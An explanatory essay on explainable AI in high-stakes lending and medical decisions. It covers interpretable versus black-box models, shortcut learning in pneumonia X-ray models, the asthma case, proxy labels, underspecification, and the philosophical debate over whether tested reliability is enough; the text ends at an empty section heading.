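# Explainability as Risk Management in High-Stakes AI Decisions

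## Opaque models, readable models and what counts as an explanation

Explainable AI is research on making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build, use or are affected by the models. Most of the argument about it concerns high-stakes decisions, where errors can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or access to credit. Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation of a model and whether a well-tested model needs one.

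Two invented cases illustrate such decisions. In the first, a bank's model estimates a loan applicant's chance of default at 31%, and the bank refuses the loan because its limit is 20%. In the second, a family doctor holds an optical scanner against a patient's mole, the scanner's model returns a score of 8 out of 10, and the doctor recommends a biopsy. The scanner resembles a real product, DermaSensor. According to the regulatory text that Innolitics reproduces, DermaSensor displays a positive result as "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10 that rises with the lesion's similarity to malignant ones. In practice, a positive result means the doctor should refer the patient to a dermatologist.

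An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. The applicant will want to know whether the bank had the facts right and what would have to change for the next application to succeed. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor as wanting the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and some idea of how the prognosis would change if a factor changed. A developer looks for faults to repair and can work with parts of the model's internal calculations. A regulator wants to see the training data and the record of human and automated decisions to establish who is responsible. The patient mostly needs to know how serious the risk is and what to do now.

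### How a model learns and how developers measure it

The same kind of process produces both models. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, called labels, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a lesion was malignant. Each case is a list of inputs, such as income, debts and missed payments, or the intensity of the light that skin scatters back at each wavelength. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the formula's outputs match the labels as closely as it can make them. Developers usually don't specify which inputs should matter, and the procedure keeps whatever pattern reduces the error. MedTech Dive reports that DermaSensor's developers trained their model on more than 20,000 recordings from over 4,500 lesions.

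A flexible formula can fit its training cases almost perfectly by memorising their accidents, so developers judge it on held-out cases, which played no part in the training. Someone chooses a threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no. If "positive" means cancer (or, for the bank, default), the usual measures are:

- accuracy = correct results ÷ all cases
- sensitivity = positive cases that the model flags ÷ all positive cases
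- specificity = negative cases that the model clears ÷ all negative cases

Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy can differ widely for the same device. In a 2023 blinded study reported by Dermatology Times, DermaSensor flagged 42 of 44 melanomas, a sensitivity of 95.5%. Its specificity was 32.5%, and only 16% of its positive results were correct. These percentages imply that the study included about 327 lesions that were not melanoma, of which the device cleared about 106 and flagged about 221, so its accuracy was roughly 40%. A device that displayed "Monitor", the negative result, for every lesion would have been 88% accurate but missed all 44 melanomas. Whether finding 42 melanomas justifies 221 false alarms depends on the consequences of needless referrals and missed cancers, which none of these measures takes into account. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the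 other. For example, if a bank lowers its limit on predicted default risk from 20% to 10%, it will catch more future defaulters but turn away more people who would have repaid.

The figures are also specific to the cases tested. In a different trial, with 1,005 patients at 22 sites, the same device had a sensitivity of 96% for all skin cancers but 88% for melanoma, according to MedTech Dive. The gap between 88% and 95.5% may be due to chance, since the higher figure is based on only 44 melanomas and has an uncertainty range of 84.5% to 98.8%.

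The same measures can be applied to people, or to people and a model together. Primary care physicians in the larger trial reached a sensitivity of 83%. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, either one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on a model's risk score, and the model also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the model and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both cases, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). These figures measure how radiologists performed with and without the model, so they don't show the model's own sensitivity.

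### Black boxes, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

All of these measurements can be made without knowing how the model reaches its scores. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for any human to follow, as deep neural networks tend to be, or one that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, it uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it.

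The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Publishing COMPAS would let outsiders inspect it, but publishing the millions of numbers inside a neural network would not help a judge or a borrower follow it. Outsiders may be unable to tell which problem they face. DermaSensor's classifier is proprietary, so a doctor who uses it cannot check whether it is also too complex to understand. Opacity also depends on the observer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) separates what is opaque to developers from what is opaque to domain experts and to lay users.

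Developers make a model interpretable by restricting its form so that a person can see how it reaches each output. A lender, for example, might use a scorecard that adds points for a handful of facts and refuses anyone above a set total. Rudin declines to give a general definition because the useful restrictions differ by field. For tables of meaningful quantities, it often helps to keep the list of factors short, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. For images, limiting the number of pixels would make no sense. Interpretability also comes in degrees. A developer might require only that the predicted risk never fall as debt rises, and the resulting model could still be hard to follow in full.

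Afroogh and colleagues define interpretability more strictly, requiring that a model's variables and mechanisms also fit the scientific knowledge of the domain. A perfectly legible scorecard that included a medically absurd factor would not qualify. That seems a drawback, since one reason to want a legible scorecard is that a doctor can spot such a factor. Many writers in the field treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms.

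A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box in place and uses a separate method, applied after training, to account for the model's output. Three common methods work differently: LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and a saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Fidelity is how closely such an account matches what the model actually computes. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because a perfectly faithful account would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Afroogh and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of explainable AI, with the odd result that nobody could ever fully explain a black box, since a full explanation would show that the model had been interpretable. The argument holds for accounts of an entire model,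 but it leaves open how much fidelity a given purpose requires. A bank might truthfully report that an applicant's debts were the deciding factor without reproducing the whole model.

An explanation can cover a single output or a model's behaviour as a whole. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical applicant, Steve, who is refused a loan by a black box. LIME can construct a linear formula that also refuses Steve, and the bank can use it to tell him how much more income he would have needed. The formula would have different coefficients for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. Steve's answer might satisfy him, but a regulator who asks whether the model treats older applicants worse needs an account of its behaviour across all applicants. *What explainable AI is, why it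 matters*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, calls such global explanations essential for evaluating fairness and regulatory compliance.

People can also mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the world. Rudin gives the example of a lender who tells an applicant that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the output. It shows where the model's cutoff is, but it is not evidence that the applicant would repay more reliably after paying off $1,000. Gilpin and colleagues give a medical example in which a saliency map, applied to a model that looks for cancer in scans, highlights the hospital's name on the image. The map correctly shows what the model relies on, but a hospital's name has no biological connection with a tumour, even if the model is often correct because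 some hospitals see more cancer patients than others.

### Explanation and justification

That map gives a doctor a good explanation of the output and a good reason to disregard it. An explanation describes how the model arrived at an output, while a justification gives reasons to think the output is correct or the decision based on it is acceptable. If the bank says it refused the applicant because debts exceeded 45% of income, it has explained the refusal. To justify it, the bank would need evidence that people with such debts default more often, and an argument that a lender may fairly refuse them for that reason.

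Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which are whatever moved an agent to act, good or bad, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They describe a simple, public algorithm for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but also lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this algorithm, and understanding it destroys their trust. By contrast, an American appeals judge asks whether there were legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what truly moved the trial judge. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and its use can be justified.

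The sports-car example shows that a readable rule can be a bad one. It also counts in favour of readable rules, because people found the flaw by reading the rule. An explanation can therefore be useful without justifying a decision, because it can reveal that the decision is unjustifiable.

Trust is a state of the user, whereas a system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated use. Gilpin and colleagues worry about explanations that lead users to trust a system that isn't trustworthy. They cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people are content with empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

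### Where the dispute came from

The gap between explaining a decision and justifying it was already a practical problem in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose rules people wrote by hand. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) examines the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The advisor's programmers understood how it worked, and it could translate its own code into English. It could state, for instance, that if the patient's serum calcium was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75. But medical students and fellows who tried the program also asked why a reduction was reasonable, and its explanations fell short of justification because the code didn't include the reason, which was that high calcium makes a patient more sensitive to the drug. The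 programmers knew this, but the program could run without it, much as a cook can follow a recipe, in Swartout's comparison, without knowing what the baking powder is for. Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system in which a second program wrote the advisor from stated medical facts and principles and recorded each step, so that it could later give the reasons.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice ranked highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample probably overrepresented physicians interested in computing, since 85 of them had signed up for a course on medical computing. Because the survey asked only what physicians wanted, it cannot show whether explanations would have improved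 anyone's decisions.

Models that learn from data later replaced most hand-written rules, and the readable trace of inference steps disappeared with the rules. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give its goal as systems that users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The programme backed work on deep networks that learn more explainable features, on interpretable models, and on methods that infer an approximate account of a black box from its inputs and outputs. It started from a supposed tension between predictive performance and explainability, which Gunning and Aha illustrate with a "notional" chart that ranks deep learning highest on performance and lowest on explainability, with decision trees the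 reverse.

Rudin attacked that chart in a 2019 journal paper, objecting that it was not based on data and that its axes had no units. Rudin added that years of work on health care, criminal justice and credit had not turned up one high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Afroogh and colleagues also blame the DARPA programme for pulling the field towards post-hoc methods and treating interpretable models as an afterthought, although such models were among the programme's own strategies.

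Researchers now hold three competing positions on black-box models. Some would keep them where they predict best and explain each output to users, so that users can judge when to rely on it. Rudin and others would bar them from high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well, which they expect to be nearly everywhere. Others, including Afroogh and colleagues, would have qualified experts test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and would base the decision to use it on the results.

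## What a model's accuracy does and does not show

A developer who reports that a model is 93% accurate has counted how often its output matched a label in a set of past cases. A doctor or loan officer who relies on the model acts on a single output, about a single person, in order to achieve something. The argument that accuracy cannot justify reliance by itself starts from that difference:

1. Accuracy is an average over past cases, scored against a label that someone chose.
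2. Reliance concerns new cases, particular people and a real goal, such as keeping patients alive.
3. High accuracy therefore supports reliance only if the new cases resemble the old ones, the label matches the goal, and the errors are tolerable for the people who bear them.
4. A model can be highly accurate even when one of these conditions fails.
5. So accuracy alone does not show that a model deserves reliance.

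The conclusion allows that accuracy matters, and it doesn't imply that an explanation would supply what is missing. People who think testing is enough can accept all five steps, because they can propose to test the conditions in step 3 as well. The remaining disagreement is about how far testing can establish those conditions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that one version of the view that testing is enough already requires more than a good test score. On that version, a system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would be unreliable however well it matched its labels, because experts don't regard face shape as a sign of criminality.

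An accuracy figure can lead people to trust a model that isn't trustworthy. Petkovic (2022), in *It is not "accuracy vs. explainability"*, observes that air passengers trust autopilots they don't understand because they know that an agency has certified the aircraft. Their trust is well placed if the agency tested for the right things. A doctor who trusts a skin scanner because of its published sensitivity also depends on other people's tests, which may have been done on different patients for a different purpose. Trustworthiness also depends on the use, so a model might deserve trust for forecasting how many beds a hospital will need next month but not for deciding which patients get them.

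### Shortcuts and new hospitals

A hypothetical model looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Patients who can walk go to the radiology department, and staff wheel a portable scanner to the others. Training produces one rule, which is to classify a patient as ill whenever the image came from the portable scanner. In hospital A, 300 of 1,000 patients are ill, and staff used the portable scanner for 90% of the ill and 5% of the well. Hospital B has the same number of ill patients, but staff used the portable scanner for half of the ill and half of the well.

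| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 270 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Well patients cleared | 665 of 700 | 350 of 700 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 50% |

The rule is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere. The change in how staff use the scanner is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and the cases it is later used on. Testing the model on held-out cases from hospital A would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works for them too. Even in hospital A, the rule is less useful than its 93.5% accuracy suggests, because it mostly repeats staff's earlier judgement about who was too ill to move and misses all 30 of the ill patients who walked to radiology.

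Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found something similar in a real study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

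In the training data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital alone would have reached 0.861 on the combined test. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from both sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

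The model ranked patients in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, about as well as it ranked them within either of its home hospitals. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The score of 0.931 on the combined test overstated the model's ability, because much of the task was to tell Mount Sinai images from NIH ones. A hospital in Indiana that relied on that score would have had far more false alarms than it expected. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases, specificity was 70.6% in the combined test and 23.0% in Indiana, where the model would have flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 images without pneumonia.

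To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients in which 5% had pneumonia overall and only the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so chance may account for some of that fall. The rise is much more certain, and the difference in rates alone caused it.

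A model can rely on misleading cues even in the hospital where it was trained. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images only after looking through them by hand.

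Shortcuts of this kind also affect the diagnosis of moles. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A new mole examined by a family doctor would not have these markings.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

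A pattern can also hold in every hospital and still be dangerous to act on. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Home treatment is cheaper and keeps low-risk patients away from the hazards of a hospital. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom about 11% died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, other diseases, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a logistic regression (a formula with one weight per factor) and a method that learns if-then rules.

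The models did well on the researchers' main measure, the share of patients predicted to survive who died. Among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, fewer than 1.5% died. The models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point, whether they predicted survival for 10% of patients or 60%.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so asthma appeared protective. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have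 withdrawn the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

The neural networks had the highest AUC in the project. On one dataset they scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they scored about 0.02 higher. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. It knew several ways to fix this, such as deleting the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatics, but it couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team decided to use only models it could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

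Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible readable model, which adds up a separate risk curve for each factor, on the same 14,199 patients. It too treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they left this for further investigation. Researchers on the original project had missed the lung disease and chest pain patterns, even though some of their models were readable.

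Defenders of opaque models can reasonably reply that the model was right about the risk of death under standard care, which was what its training data recorded. Treatment had affected every patient's outcome, not just the asthmatics', so nobody should have expected those records to show the risk of staying at home. On this view, the mistake was in how people proposed to use the predictions. The predictions could have been used differently, for example to find groups of patients who do badly under standard care and might benefit from more.

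The reply is correct about the model, and it supports the claim that accuracy is not enough. The models predicted held-out cases well, but this did not show whether using them to send people home was safe. Cooper and colleagues themselves called in 1997 for careful validation before any use, preferably in randomised trials.

The reply is a stronger objection to the popular lesson that the case proves the need for readable models. Anyone who noticed that all 14,199 patients had been in hospital could have foreseen the problem without looking inside a model. Reading the rule also showed which patients were in danger, which the general worry about the data would not have revealed. But a reader can catch only the patterns that look wrong. If pneumonia patients with some other disease die 40% of the time at home and 15% of the time in hospital, a model trained on hospital records will correctly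 treat that disease as a sign of above-average risk. A doctor would find that plausible and leave it alone, although it greatly understates the danger of sending those patients home. The corrected weight for asthma also had to come from medical opinion, because the records included nobody treated at home.

The evidence for the story is also weaker than its fame suggests. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how they would have fared without it. A rule learner had learned the pattern, and they infer from this that the neural networks had too.

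### Labels that stand in for the goal

The pneumonia project used death under hospital care as a proxy for danger at home. Researchers often need such proxy labels because the outcome they care about is hard to observe. A later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), came closer to measuring the danger at home. It included outpatients among its 2,287 patients, and its label covered death, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. A patient saved from respiratory failure by intensive care would therefore count as a bad outcome. The new label still depended on treatment, because good early care could also prevent the complications.

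Using the cost of health care to measure the need for it causes a different problem. An insurer that wants to offer extra help to its sickest members might train a model to predict next year's medical bills, which are easy to count. But two equally sick people can have very different bills if one of them lives far from a clinic or can't afford to miss work for appointments. Even a model that predicted every bill to the dollar would rank that person as less in need of help, because bills don't reliably measure how sick people are.

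The same disease label may mean different things at different hospitals. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the NIH or Indiana X-rays. This may explain part of the large difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. An X-ray also cannot establish pneumonia by itself, because the diagnosis depends on the patient's symptoms too.

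Lenders face a version of the pneumonia problem. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its test cases leave out everyone it refused. A model might be very accurate for past borrowers but poor at judging the kinds of applicants the bank has always refused. The terms of a loan also affect the outcome, as treatment does in medicine. Someone who defaults at 25% interest might have repaid the same sum at 8%, but the bank would still label the loan a default.

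### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Even with the right label and representative cases, a good score may not show how a model will behave. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out cases. They distinguish this from problems like the surgical ink, which helped to predict the label, so any model with the best possible score would have had to use it. In an underspecified process, some of the best-scoring models rely on a shortcut and others don't, and which one the developer gets depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

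D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to identify skin conditions, using the same data and procedure and changing only some of the random starting values. The models' accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall. A developer could therefore have released a model with a larger or smaller accuracy gap between patients of different skin types without knowing there was a choice. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that this result is tentative. They compared the variation in four skin types with what random sampling would produce, and only type IV stood out, with a p-value of 0.03. By chance alone, at least one of four such comparisons would have a p-value that low about one time in nine.

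Their evidence from language models is stronger. They produced 100 versions of a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, differing only in random settings. Every version's accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each version's associations between gender and occupation followed the actual share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a version's accuracy barely predicted where it fell in that range. Two diagnostic models with the same score could likewise differ in ways that a hospital couldn't see from the score.

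A model's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups because small groups barely affect it. If a bank's model is right about 60% of 500 applicants who recently moved from abroad and 91.6% of the other 9,500, its overall accuracy is 90%. Raising accuracy for the newcomers to 90% would add only 1.5 points to the total.

### What more testing could settle

Developers can close several of these gaps with better tests. They can test a model at hospitals whose data wasn't used to train it, as Zech and colleagues did, and report results separately for each group of patients. They can train the same model several times and compare the versions. D'Amour and colleagues also describe tests that change one detail of a case to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. If the developers of the invented pneumonia model had scanned the same patients with both machines, they would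 have discovered its rule.

Tests under working conditions can reveal faults that tests on a clean dataset miss. Rudin points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if clerks get 1% of them wrong, over half of the completed forms will contain at least one error. A trial can also measure the decisions people make with a model's help. Buijsman stresses that these decisions can be poor even when the model is accurate, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

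Testing a model in more places won't expose a shortcut that works in all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well at every hospital where the images include treated patients, but miss new patients in an emergency department, who have no tube yet. A separate test on untreated patients would reveal the fault, but someone would have to think of it. This is one reason Petkovic recommends checking which inputs or image regions a model relies on, as well as its accuracy. A developer who saw that the model depended on the tube would know to test it on patients without one.

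Some tests of a model need outcomes that nobody has observed. A bank could collect them by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting the losses and counting how many repay. Doctors could not ethically send asthmatics with pneumonia home at random to find out how many die, so researchers have to estimate the risk from what they know about the disease and its treatment. More hospital records of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty.

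A test on database records also cannot account for facts the database leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to combine that with the score somehow. Likewise, a family doctor may know that a mole has changed shape since last month, which the scanner does not measure. The scanner's sensitivity measures its performance across many patients, so it doesn't show how much weight the doctor should give that change in this one.

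Finally, testing can show how many errors a model makes, but not which ones are acceptable. As with the skin scanner's false alarms, that depends on how patients, doctors and whoever pays for the appointments value the outcomes.

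## The argument that tested reliability is enough

Some philosophers and doctors believe a model is worth relying on once it has been thoroughly tested for a stated use, even if no one can explain its outputs. They think a general demand for explanations would harm patients.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019, starting from the fact that doctors often can't explain why ordinary treatments work. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) repeat two of his examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works.

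Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Doctors also gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, based on another plausible theory that turned out to be false. In a trial of large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

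London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, careful testing is a better guide than theory. A rule favouring readable models could therefore lead to more deaths. If 700 women in a screening programme had cancer, and a black box would find 81% of the cases and a readable model 78%, choosing the readable model would mean missing 21 more cases. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for such losses. Patients may agree. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

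The history supports part of this argument, since it shows that an explanation cannot replace a trial. But surgeons who performed radical mastectomies had a theory instead of a trial, so the operation's failure is not evidence against having both. The failed theories were also about disease, whereas an explanation of a model is about software. The finding that a model relies on a hospital's name, for example, doesn't depend on any theory of cancer.

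### Reliability as a reason for belief

London's argument draws on medical history, while *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) starts from a theory of knowledge called reliabilism. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain the process. Most people who read a thermometer couldn't say how it works, yet they are justified in believing the temperature it shows.

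Durán and Jongsma apply a version called computational reliabilism to a hypothetical system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is a reliable system that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish its reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
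- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it
- the history of successes and failures of similar systems
- the judgement of experts in the field

This is a much more demanding standard than a test score. A later definition that Buijsman quotes also covers how people specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm. By this standard, reliability also depends on where the system is used. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

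The standard is also vague. Ganapini (2021), in a summary of *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, finds the indicators "still quite unclear". Durán and Jongsma don't say how much of each kind of evidence is enough, or what to do when a system passes validation but experts doubt it. They are also inconsistent, presenting computational reliabilism as a way to trust black boxes without transparency but later calling transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

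Their main objection to post-hoc explanations is that the explaining program is itself opaque. A doctor who sees a heat map over a mole has no more reason to trust the program that drew the map than the model that scored the mole. But a reliabilist should accept an opaque explaining program if tests show that it describes models correctly. The objection also doesn't apply to interpretable models, because a doctor who reads a scorecard is reading the model itself.

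Durán and Jongsma limit their conclusion to belief. A doctor may be justified in believing a reliable model without being justified in acting on its output alone. In their example, a model correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Doctors concerned for the baby's safety could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. The choice depends on how doctors and parents weigh the two dangers, and explaining how the model reached its prediction wouldn't settle it.

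### Three problems that explanations are supposed to solve

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, and should look for the most direct way to achieve those ends. Krishnan considers three, concerning justification, discrimination and reconciliation.

Krishnan takes the reliabilist view that a sufficiently reliable process justifies belief in its outputs, and doubts that explanations would justify anything. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes the comparison with someone who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing". This is a good point about raw descriptions of a network, but a simpler finding, such as a model's reliance on surgical ink, can give a doctor reason to doubt a score.

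Critics also worry that a black box could hide discrimination. According to Buijsman, Krishnan replies that people can find bias in the distribution of a model's outcomes and correct it without interpreting the model. A bank could compare how often its model refuses men and women who later prove able to repay, if it has the outcomes and records each applicant's sex. This comparison measures the disparity directly, which reading a complicated formula may not do. However, it covers only the groups that someone thought to compare, and it doesn't show which input causes the disparity, information that would help the bank repair the model.

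The reconciliation problem arises when a model and a person disagree. A doctor who thinks a mole is harmless and sees a score of 8 might want the model's reasons to decide which of them is wrong. A reliabilist can answer that track records are enough. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, both give yes-or-no answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, and the model will be right in 69% of those, so the doctor should usually defer.

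The calculation assumes that this disagreement is like the others. If the doctor knows something that wasn't in the model's input, such as that the mole changed shape last month, the overall track records are the wrong ones to compare. Researchers could measure who tends to be right when doctors override the model for that reason, but they would need many such cases. A doctor who knew which facts the model had used could judge at once whether the missing fact should change the answer.

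Krishnan argues that those who want explanations should have to say what they want them for and show that no other method would do as well. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

### Whether people are black boxes too

Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they cannot inspect, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a model. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and others, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and hide this, even from themselves, by inventing reasons afterwards. London adds that both people and black boxes are interpretable if that means someone can offer a plausible story after the fact, but neither is if it means someone can work through every step that led to the decision.

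Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about responsibility. Doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still held responsible for mistakes they make in using them. Durán and Jongsma think doctors could be accountable for using an opaque model in the same way.

One difference is that people can question a doctor. If a colleague asks whether the doctor considered a patient's kidney disease, the doctor may realise they hadn't and change the prescription. This corrects the error even if the doctor's account of the original reasoning is unreliable. People also have long experience of how doctors go wrong, whereas a model's mistakes can be bizarre. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light. A fault in a widely sold model also affects patients in every hospital that uses it, rather than just one doctor's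 patients.

Some of the differences favour the model. Researchers can run it on 10,000 old cases overnight, measure its errors and run it again after a repair, which would be impossible with a doctor. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with human minds is a powerful argument against banning opaque models entirely. They add that interpretable models might still be preferable, since doctors being hard to inspect is no reason to choose a tool with the same defect when a better one exists.

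### What testing has to include

London would require evidence of reliability instead of explanations. Each model should have a designated use, much as a drug has approved indications, and regulators should discourage uses that nobody has validated, such as using the pneumonia models to decide whom to send home. Developers should test a model on several datasets that reflect the range of real settings and look for conditions in which it fails. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow new patients and measure outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals that adopt it should keep auditing its performance as medical practice changes.

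Without such checks, a faulty model can reach patients. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a sepsis-prediction model sold by Epic, a maker of health-records software. A 2021 investigation found that the model performed worse than Epic claimed and raised many false alarms. It also relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as a test they had ordered for it. Hackstadt blames the model's opacity for hiding this circularity. A defender of testing could equally blame the hospitals for adopting the model before anyone independent had checked it.

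### A trial of breast screening

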